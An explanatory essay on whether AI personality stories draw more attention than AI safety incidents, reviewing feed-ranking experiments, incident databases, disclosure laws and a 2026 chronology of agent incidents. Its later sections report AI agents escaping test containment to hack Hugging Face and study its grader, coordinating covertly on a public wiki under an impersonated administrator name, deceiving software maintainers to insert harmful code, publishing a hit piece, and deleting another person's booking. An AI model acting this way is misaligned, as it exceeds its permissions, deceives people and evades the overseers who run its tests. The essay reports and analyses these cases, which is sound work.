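*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes an experiment run without X's cooperation. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, it moved those posts down some people's feeds and up others'. Seeing fewer of them warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about as much. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of change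 in the American population. The effect on an individual is small, though the experiment was also short.

The largest experiments seem to contradict all this. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 election. They gave some users a time-ordered feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes, polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly.

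These results conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in the Meta experiments started with a ranked feed, and the researchers switched the test group to a time-ordered one. Gauthier's team tested the same switch on X and also found little effect. It did find effects when people with a time-ordered feed switched to a ranked one, which the Meta experiments didn't test. The Meta experiments are therefore good evidence that switching to time order during an election season won't undo much, but poor evidence that ranking never shaped people's opinions.

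The feed experiments also add to the doubts about using time order as a baseline. On Facebook, showing posts in time order cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out in *Science* that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in force for part of the experiment, so the ranked feed may have contained less misinformation than usual. Showing posts about AI in time order might likewise mean less abuse and more rumour than ranking them.

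### What carries over to AI

The result on anger probably applies to posts about AI too, since the ranking model learns from people's reactions whatever the subject. But people can be as angry about a safety incident as about a feud, so ranking that favours anger could promote angry posts about either over calm ones.

The drop in posts from traditional news outlets may matter more for AI. Journalists do much of the reporting that establishes what happened in an incident, whereas people in the industry often quarrel on X itself. Ranking that favours activists over news outlets would tend to give the quarrels more prominence than incidents, although users can publicise an incident themselves by posting screenshots of a misbehaving agent.

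It's much less clear that the findings on partisan hostility apply, because most people don't take sides in a fight between two AI companies. Among campaigners and researchers who do, ranking may well work as it does in party politics. The effects on opinion are harder still to predict. People with weak views on AI might be easier to sway than committed partisans, or they might scroll past.

On this evidence, ranking probably adds to the imbalance within the AI community on X. The case that it does so for the general public is much weaker, because the same ranking may also promote posts about frightening incidents, and many users may see little of either.

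An audit could settle fairly cheaply whether ranking favors personality stories over other AI posts. Researchers would collect the ranked and time-ordered feeds of the same users, as Milli's team did, and sort the AI posts into personality stories, incidents and arguments about risk. If the time-ordered feeds had three personality stories for every incident post and the ranked feeds had six, ranking would have doubled the imbalance. The sample would have to include plenty of people who don't follow AI accounts, or the results would describe only the feeds of people in the industry.

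### When the owner is a party to the dispute

The interests of X's owner, Elon Musk, could also affect what people see there, regardless of the engagement weights. X ranks posts about his disputes, such as his lawsuit against OpenAI, as well as reports of Grok's failures.

There is some evidence that Musk's position influenced Twitter's engineers. The 2023 code labelled tweets by Musk and fed statistics on them into the system for testing new features. Twitter deleted that code after outsiders noticed it. Messing thought the labelling was consistent with reports that engineers worried about how changes would affect Musk's experience of the site. Tracking Musk's reach does not show that Twitter raised it, though Messing also mentioned reports of a feature that did. Bekavac and Mayer found references from 2023 to filters against "competitor" accounts and links, in code that no longer ran by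 2025.

Similar suspicions existed before Musk bought Twitter. Many conservatives believed the platform was restricting their reach when Jack Dorsey ran it, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published* from Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute.

None of this shows that X hides Grok's failures or promotes bad news about OpenAI, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if X did. In the 2025 code, Grok could label posts as "slop" or "low quality", and X did not publish what those labels meant. The file that users can now download helps a little, but it covers only their own accounts. A better check would compare how the ranked feed treats posts about similar incidents at xAI and at its rivals, written by accounts of similar size. If the feed treated those posts differently, changing the weight on replies would not fix the problem.

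### Other ways to rank

Ranking by approval across opposed groups, often called bridging, rewards material that people who usually disagree both rate well. X uses it for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for other people's posts. Roughly, the system explains each rating of a note like this:

rating ≈ average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

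The last term accounts for approval that comes from being on the same side. A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness remains high after this adjustment. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimates that posts got about 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared. The study tested attaching notes to posts, and ranking a whole feed this way could have different effects.

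On AI, a bridging feed might rank an incident report with logs, accepted by both enthusiasts and worriers, above an accusation that pleases one camp. It would also rank a sound warning low if enthusiasts rejected it, which is a serious drawback when the warning is early and the evidence is still thin.

Platforms could also ask users what they want. When Milli's team ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, users saw less anger and hostility, but possibly more material that agreed with what they already believed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting order did not correlate with that of the engagement feed. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) likewise distinguished between what draws engagement and what an ideal feed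 would put first. Readers might well say they want incident reports but reply to posts about quarrels instead.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, proposed lowering a post's score unless the model predicts that it will draw enough replies and quotes, which they treat as signs of thought. In a simulation built from about 40 million tweets on the 2024 American election, this rule reduced exposure to low-credibility sources without reducing overall engagement, whereas retuning the weights did little or made matters worse.

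In the example above, their rule would hurt the incident report, which draws likes and saves but few replies, and not the quarrel. Yet simply giving replies less weight to limit feuds could also reduce the reach of reliable reporting. In their data, among election tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of the engagement with credible sources and 33.0% with low-credibility ones.

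## Counting posts, articles and recorded incidents

Ranking only reorders what people have already written. To test claim 1, that personality stories draw more attention than comparable safety incidents, researchers need to count real posts and articles and the reactions to them. Several teams have counted large numbers of posts and articles about AI, but nearly always to answer a different question.

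### Posts and votes

Between November 2022 and June 2023, the first months after ChatGPT came out, 15,291 X users with "scientist", "researcher" or "professor" in their profiles wrote 50,487 posts about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Education was their most common topic. In a sample of 99 posts, those that helped readers drew more likes, replies and reposts than the rest. Posts that judged something also drew more likes and reposts, while posts that corrected a mistake drew fewer likes.

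This does not support the complaint, but it is only weak evidence against it. The helpful posts had an estimated 19 times as many likes, but the estimate covered only 99 posts and did not adjust for follower numbers, so a few authors with huge followings could produce a gap that size. The roles also do not separate posts by subject, since a helpful post might explain either a software fault or a lawsuit between two founders.

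LessWrong is a forum where people who worry about advanced AI write long arguments. Across 884 of its posts on AI risk from late 2021 to late 2023, the balance shifted after ChatGPT's release from hypothetical superintelligence towards concrete dangers from the misuse of existing systems, such as writing malware. Most authors wrote about both. These figures measure what members wrote, not what readers noticed. The program that classified the posts had to assign each one to one of those two kinds of danger, so it could not have detected gossip.

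The Effective Altruism Forum offers better evidence for the complaint. It serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the movement's members work on AI risk. Readers' votes give each post a score, called karma, which helps determine how long the post stays on the front page. In 2022 the ten posts with the most karma were all about the movement itself, although such posts received less than a third of all karma.

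The forum's staff attributed this to the number of people who felt able to vote. Suppose 100 readers can follow a post about clinical trials and 60 of them upvote it, for a score of 60. If 800 readers have an opinion about a dispute in the movement, 200 might upvote the post about it and 40 downvote it, for a score of 160. The post about the dispute scores higher even though a much smaller share of those readers upvoted it, and it then stays on the front page longer and collects more votes. The forum later gave community posts their own section.

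People may post more about personalities than about safety incidents even if they have no special appetite for gossip. Anyone can have a view on whether an executive behaved badly, but far fewer people can judge a report about a misconfigured server. If so, writers could help more people join the discussion by describing incidents in plain language.

The forum is still an imperfect parallel, because posts about a community can discuss strategy or governance without dwelling on anyone's character. Members also had good reason to discuss the late 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors. Some members objected to the staff's analysis on similar grounds, asking who was entitled to say which posts mattered more.

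### What the press covers

Newspapers have tended to treat AI as business news, according to research that Nielsen reviews in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Nearly 60% of British news articles about AI from 2018 covered industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A Canadian team found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies found mostly positive coverage.

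That suggests product news may crowd out both quarrels and incidents, a possibility the complaint leaves out. However, much of this research predates the boom in generative AI, and early research on British headlines since then found that they alternated between promise and danger. Nielsen also reports the opposing view of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who argues that talk of extinction has diverted journalists from present harms such as discrimination.

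More recently, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied which dangers the press reports. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, they collected 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify harmful effects of AI and sort them by type. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common. In the United States, right-leaning outlets emphasized malicious use most, while left-leaning outlets focused most on socioeconomic and environmental harms.

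Reports of misbehaving agents therefore compete with stories about jobs and power stations as well as with gossip. The sample can't show how much coverage gossip gets, because the researchers excluded articles that reported no harm. It also leans towards free news sites, because the researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they identified.

The largest collection covers millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined it with interviews with 57 AI professionals. They found three recurring debates, over how people build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow it down. They studied how people make sense of AI, so they did not measure which posts drew reactions.

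### A direct comparison

No published study seems to have compared reactions to AI personality stories with reactions to AI incidents, although a direct test is feasible. The closest work from 2026, an analysis of 10,000 posts attacking safety advocates, covers only one side of a dispute.

Researchers would pair each post about an incident with a personality story posted the same week by an account with a similar number of followers. Without this matching, a difference in attention could be due to the size of the account's following or to other news that week, such as an election. Coders would classify the posts without seeing the author's name or any counts, because knowing that a post went viral could make them more likely to label it gossip.

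A separate group would rate severity, also without seeing the counts. For incidents, they could score the damage, how far the system exceeded its permissions and how hard it was to stop. Personality stories are harder to rate, but raters could score how much the event changes who controls the technology. A chief executive's dismissal would score high and an exchange of insults low. Researchers could then compare stories of similar importance, as claim 1 requires.

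Researchers would need to count views as well as reactions. Suppose an incident post has 100,000 views and 3,000 reactions, and a feud post has 200,000 views and 4,000 reactions. The feud post got more of both, but the incident post drew reactions at a higher rate, 3% against 2%. Anyone who counted only reactions would miss that the platform had shown the feud post twice as often.

The sample would also have to be large, because view counts vary widely. Suppose the two posts in a typical pair differ by a factor of about seven, in either direction (a standard deviation of 2 in the natural logarithm of the ratio). With 25 pairs, the margin of error would be a factor of about 2.2, so researchers could not distinguish a doubling from chance. With 400 pairs, it would be about 1.2.

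The hardest part is finding the incidents. Researchers who started from viral posts or news stories would miss the incidents that nobody noticed, which are the ones the complaint is about.

### From event to database entry

The incident databases can't fill that gap, because they rely mostly on press reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses a media article to represent each of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC repository, the three best-known databases.

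Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the path into a database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone can notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
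5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

An incident must pass six filters to reach the database, and the losses compound. If one kind of incident has a 90% chance of passing each filter, about 53% of cases reach the database. If another kind has a 50% chance at each, fewer than 2% do. Someone who counted entries would think the first kind was about 34 times as common, even if the two happened equally often.

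Failures are most likely to be recorded when they are dramatic and novel and have vocal English-speaking victims, such as when an American chatbot produces something shocking that goes viral. Slow, diffuse harms are the least likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. If an AI agent oversteps its permissions inside a company, the incident will probably not be disclosed, because the engineers who notice have little reason to tell anyone outside.

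Attention sometimes helps to create an incident from a flaw that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes a Twitter user who in 2020 posted two long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's software cropped both images to show McConnell. The post went viral, other people ran the same test with different faces, and Twitter stopped cropping images automatically.

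That case is also evidence against a sweeping version of the complaint. Two famous faces made the flaw easy to see, but the story was about the software. Shaffer Shane thinks it spread partly because anyone could repeat the test and show the result in a screenshot. Outsiders can seldom rerun an agent incident, and a screenshot is seldom enough to show what happened.

### One event, ten entries

The OECD's monitor groups news articles automatically and may record articles published more than four days apart as separate events. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the break-in, with a timeline that runs into September.

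The OECD's monitor had at least six entries by the end of July. The first was *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) followed on 25 July, and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) on 26 July. Two more appeared on 28 July. *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) added a second victim, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four more platforms. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) followed on 31 July.

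Four later entries returned to the event alongside other news:

- 16 August: the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), which is about a company reorganisation.
- 23 August: the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), which combines it with incidents involving Meta's and Anthropic's models.
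- 27 August: the OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), which starts from a new product feature.
- 6 September: the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), which mentions it next to a different incident.

Some of the ten entries contain new incidents, but counting each entry as a separate escape would badly overstate how often agents had escaped. The four-day window can't be the only cause of the duplicates, because the entries of 25, 26 and 28 July fall within four days of one another. Matching on dates would not reliably catch the duplicates, because the 25 July summary gives the date of the break-in as 11 to 13 July and the 26 July summary gives it as 22 July.

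Duplicates can greatly inflate a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The monitor's raw totals probably reflect how much the press wrote about AI failures more than how many failures occurred.

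The AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event, but the number of reports attached to an event isn't a reliable measure of attention. By 30 July, its *ai agent system developers* page showed 12 reports for the Hugging Face break-in and one for an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta safety director's emails, which doesn't necessarily mean the break-in got 12 times as much attention.

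In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, between 1 and 58 per incident, and found that one prolific volunteer had often submitted most of an incident's reports. One such volunteer said they stopped looking for articles when new ones no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. An incident's report count therefore depends on how many articles exist, how varied they are and how much free time a volunteer has.

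A small group of people also shapes which incidents get into the database. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%.

### Correcting for attention

If press interest inflates the counts, researchers could try to measure that interest and subtract it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried this with 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. In simplified form, their model was:

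log(expected incidents) = a + log(exposure) + b × search interest

Search interest is how often people looked up "deepfake" on Google. Exposure is how widely people use the tools, which the researchers estimated from how many programmers had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub. In the model, the expected number of incidents doubles when use doubles, so only a rise beyond that suggests greater risk.

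Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. That result held under different model settings, though it depends on how good the two stand-ins are. Bookmarks are a crude measure of how many fakes people make. People also look up deepfakes after hearing about a serious case, so subtracting search interest may remove some of the real risk along with the hype.

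Nobody has an independent count of deepfakes to check this against, but there is one for self-driving car collisions, because California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly numbers had a correlation of only 0.123, so one explained about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for late press reports raised the correlation to 0.199 at most.

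The researchers also used each series to classify every month by how serious the problem was and whether it was growing. The classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A government official relying on the press-based record would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were rising.

Part of the mismatch between the official collision reports and the database is harmless, because some of the reports describe minor bumps and the database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising. But AI agents have no equivalent of the collision reports, so researchers who count agent incidents cannot tell how far off their counts are.

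Mistakes can also return to the press. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database, which volunteers had built largely from news stories, published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, *The Guardian* used the database as the source for a story reporting that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### What companies tell investors

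Company filings provide a record of risks outside journalism. Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether these filings had covered the kinds of harm that later occurred.

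They merged the three main databases into 9,001 incidents and used language models to sort both the incidents and the filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed reports both before and after:

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
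| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. That gap is roughly what one would expect from a rule written for investors, since disinformation is less likely than a faulty product to cost the company money.

A filing counts as a match even if it only mentions the type of risk. Meta's annual report of January 2026, for example, warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" without describing a particular case. The result for system failures, which would include most agent incidents, is therefore less encouraging than it first looks. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents.

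The comparison also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most here, because they were not registered with the SEC. OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any registered company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

### Reports that the law requires

Several laws require incidents to be reported whether or not anyone finds them interesting, but most of the reports go only to officials.

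| Law | Who must report what | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems: serious incidents | National authorities | Law since 2024, with duties that start in stages |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Law since 2024, with duties that start in stages |
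| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading developers: catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State officials | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | State officials | Starts in January 2027 |
| California's rules on testing self-driving cars | Testing companies: every collision within ten days, and miles driven each year | State officials and researchers | In force |
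| US securities law | Registered companies: risks important to investors | The public | In force, with no rule specific to AI |

The European reports go to different bodies, and nobody is responsible for combining or publishing them. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the Act's definition of a serious incident for leaving out harms that most people would call serious. The California and New York laws are the most relevant to this debate because they cover loss of control, but neither requires the state to publish the reports. As of May 2026, the researchers knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

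Officials in California or the EU may therefore know of agent incidents that no newspaper has covered, but researchers can't use those reports to build the matched sample described above. Self-driving cars are the exception, because there is a list of collisions that doesn't depend on the press. Researchers could already use it to test whether crashes involving a well-known company or a named victim get more coverage than others of similar severity.

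## The agent incidents of 2026 and the attention they received

The events of 2026 are a hard test for claim 1. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the story was international news within two days of the company's admission. It returned at the end of August and was still making headlines in November, although it involved no feud between executives. Several other incidents got much less attention, including one that some writers on AI safety found more worrying.

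### Five incidents and their dates

The peaks in this table are rough estimates from when coverage clustered, because good counts of views or searches for these incidents are scarce.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | When attention peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks a volunteer programmer in a blog post | 11 February | 12 February | Mid-February |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July, ending on the 13th | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | The week after 21 July, and again in the last days of August |
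| Claude models get into three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | Around the start of August |
| Agents target real people in UK government tests | 25 to 28 July | 4 August | First week of August |
| OpenAI agents use a public wiki as a message board | From 11 May | Early September | Early to mid-September |

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. He described the incident the next day in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Several news outlets covered it within days, and on 19 February Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) linked to a *Wall Street Journal*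 article about it. The person running the agent later came forward anonymously and, according to a later post on The Shamblog, called it a social experiment.

The Hugging Face break-in started as an internal OpenAI test of AI agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got out and spent several days attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in, and on 21 July the two companies attributed the attack to OpenAI's models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Lu and Bengio (2026) report in *AI Safety* that OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating without permission in late May but had not understood what it meant.

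The two announcements form a small natural experiment in what draws attention. From 16 July anyone could read that an agent had hacked a well-known company by itself. Yet *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), published by the Associated Press, dates the incident to 21 July, and the programmer Simon Willison's log of such cases, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), starts on 22 July. OpenAI's name probably explains much of the difference in attention, though the second announcement also revealed that the agents had escaped from a test.

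The news prompted Anthropic to check its own records. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, it reported on 30 July that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incident in April. A testing partner had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet, and the instructions told Claude that everything it could reach was part of a simulation.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. In 122 runs of two hacking exercises, it found 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, invented a second person to vouch for it and sent the maintainers deceptive emails. The attempts failed, and the Institute knew of no resulting harm.

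In the wiki case, OpenAI agents being trained on web research left each other thousands of messages on an old German-language wiki. From 26 May, some of the edits appeared under a name that imitated an administrator's. Four outside researchers made this public in early September. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently known about it for months.

### Four months of headlines

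Two days after OpenAI's admission, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), in the United Arab Emirates newspaper *The National*, covered the dispute over how serious the incident was. By 28 July, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) was describing "a firestorm of industry debate", much of it about models that anyone can download. Dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source security tools, and many of the same companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban such models. So within a week the safety incident had also become a business dispute, though it concerned policy and hardly touched on anyone's character.

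A few weeks of incidents also persuaded at least one journalist that warnings about AI were worth covering. *When AI goes rogue* (The Star, 2026) recounts how its writer had once interviewed Nate Soares, who warns that superintelligent AI could end humanity, but wrote nothing because the subject seemed premature or even like scaremongering.

Attention peaked again after 26 August, when two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Newton (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that the story "roared back to life" that weekend. A long technical report put the incident back in the news more than a month after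 it was first disclosed, which one would not expect from a simple form of the complaint.

In mid-September OpenAI revealed six more incidents, which Kobie (2026) reported on the 17th in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A day later Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website for health statistics. On the 25th OpenAI said that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, and the next day it paused the training of its most advanced models. In mid-October it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

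The July attack was still in the news on 16 November, when California sued OpenAI over it (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). That was exactly four months after Hugging Face's first announcement. Reporters always had something new to write about, so the continued coverage doesn't show that the public stayed interested throughout.

Downs's theory of the issue-attention cycle predicts that interest falls as similar incidents pile up. Some of these incidents were very similar: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had break-ins during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Willison introduced the Meta case with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". But his log has seven posts from the last ten days of July, five from August, four from September and four from the first ten days of October, so at least one close observer slowed down without losing interest. A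 specialist is less likely than most people to lose interest, so a similar count for a general newspaper would be a better test.

The available view counts are for single posts. On 25 September the news account First Squawk posted on X that the websites affected by OpenAI's models included ones run by governments and universities. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus copied the post into a newsletter that day, it had 37,700 views, 30 likes, 7 replies and 3 reposts, or about one reaction per thousand views. It's impossible to tell from one post whether the subject, the dry wording or the account's usual audience was responsible for the low response.

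The OECD observed that AI incidents were getting more media attention than before but had fallen as a share of all AI news. Its note seems to predate the July attack, so this may have changed over the summer.

### Why other incidents passed quietly

Ortutay's chronology runs to 9 October and gives a rough idea of which incidents reached general readers. It includes a false tip that a Claude model sent to a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder, which the website marked as spam. It leaves out the wiki, the AI Security Institute's tests and an attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Yet Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* had called the behaviour in the Institute's tests, a failed attempt to deceive real people, the most concerning of the cases known by early August. If attention followed importance,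 that behaviour would probably have received more of it than the false tip. However, the chronology is one reporter's selection, and the technology press covered some of the omitted cases extensively.

Late disclosure may be one reason for the neglect. Between mid-May and early September, nobody outside had written a post about agents taking over a wiki, so ranking algorithms had none to show the public. In a March commentary for Fortune (2026), David Krueger complained that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, had no duty to report such incidents. His claim is a little too sweeping, given California's reporting law.

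Once an incident is public, however, a delay in disclosing it can make it a bigger story. The Australian break-in happened on 18 June and became public 98 days later, and the news coverage included Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long. Google had known about its model's break-ins since July but confirmed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, which gave the newspaper a scoop. Forlini's report also gave prominence to the months of delay, and it included two incidents that OpenAI itself had rated "critical". The AI Security Institute published its findings within about a week but didn't make Ortutay's list.

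Disclosing many incidents at once may reduce the attention each one gets. One announcement covered six incidents and another covered four, which left little room for each. By 25 September, OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible effects on their sites. A reader could easily learn that there had been many incidents without being able to describe any of them.

Technical difficulty alone doesn't explain much about the attention incidents received, because the Hugging Face attack was one of the most complicated cases. But it could be summarized in one sentence: an AI escaped from its test and hacked another company to steal the answers. This summary was partly wrong. Newton, who had repeated it, explained after the METR report that the agents had already found a way to work out the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, because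 they wrongly expected it to check their methods. The correct account is stranger and takes much longer to tell, and it appeared five weeks after the wrong one.

An easily understood incident can also go almost unnoticed. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the person at the front of the queue, which the user had not asked for, and then could not restore the booking. ABC News reported the case in August. Because it involved an ordinary user and an ordinary task, it arguably reveals more about everyday use than a hacking test does. But the harm was a lost place in a gym class, and general coverage of the summer's incidents mostly left it out.

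That leaves the lack of a human character. The Hugging Face attack made headlines without a named victim, so one can't be necessary. Still, Shambaugh's case and the AI Security Institute's worst case are unusually similar. In both, an agent pressured people who maintain free software to accept its code. The Institute's agent arguably behaved worse, since its code was harmful and the agent invented people to support it. But the Institute didn't name the maintainers, so readers couldn't hear from them.

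Shambaugh, by contrast, published four posts, spoke to reporters and could describe how it felt. Even a magazine from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance specialists, called his case "a global phenomenon". His story also kept developing. *Ars Technica* published an article with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, then withdrew it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post. The theories of social information and controversy both predict that a story like his, with a victim, two sides and new developments, will spread.

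The comparison is suggestive, but timing could explain the difference. Shambaugh was almost the only person discussing the subject in February, while the Institute published two weeks after OpenAI's admission and within a week of Anthropic's. Shambaugh could also fairly call his case the first of its kind.

These cases fit the theory of dread better than the theory that people mainly want news about people. The largest story was about loss of control, and it looked like the first of its kind. Stories also seem to have drawn more attention when they involved a familiar institution, such as OpenAI, Australia's health system or a police force. There are too few incidents to separate these factors, particularly since the same company was responsible for so many of them.

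### "Civilizations", "rogue" agents and "interactions"

A few days after the METR report, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the attack in what he called plain English. The account spread widely over the last weekend of August. Patel described the agents as three successive "civilizations" that rose and fell, and named two important agents Philip and Alexander. On 31 August he released a video reading, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (2026). A day later he released *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), an interview with one of the METR investigators.

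On Substack, the three counters that normally show likes, comments and reposts read 238, 42 and 36 for the reading, and 104, 19 and 12 for the interview. The story, in which Patel gave the incident characters without adding any people, therefore got a little over twice as many reactions as the conversation with someone who had read the evidence. One page may have been up longer than the other, and many people will have used YouTube or a podcast app instead. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if characters and a plot help a technical subject reach more people.

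The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that AI will never be conscious, objected that this language could distract from OpenAI's weak containment and testing, and could lead readers to conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini argued that talk of what the agents "wanted" directs people to the wrong problem, because the labs are in a race and security slows them down. Both objections appear in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*.

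Patel replied in an addendum that the agents' behaviour was "impossible to make sense of" without words for intention and collaboration. He said he would use the same words for an alien species that formed secret channels, organised hierarchies and sacrificed some of its members for a shared goal. The agents had also called themselves a "collective", though Gizmodo pointed out that human-sounding language from an AI is no evidence of experience. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke made a more practical case. He argued that models learn from human writing and companies train them to have personalities, so treating them as somewhat human-like is a good way to predict what they will do.

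Patel's critics and defenders are partly answering different questions. A security team that wants to predict what a group of agents will try next may benefit from asking what the agents are aiming for. A reader who wants to know who should have prevented the attack needs to learn about OpenAI's decisions, which an epic about Philip and Alexander can easily leave out.

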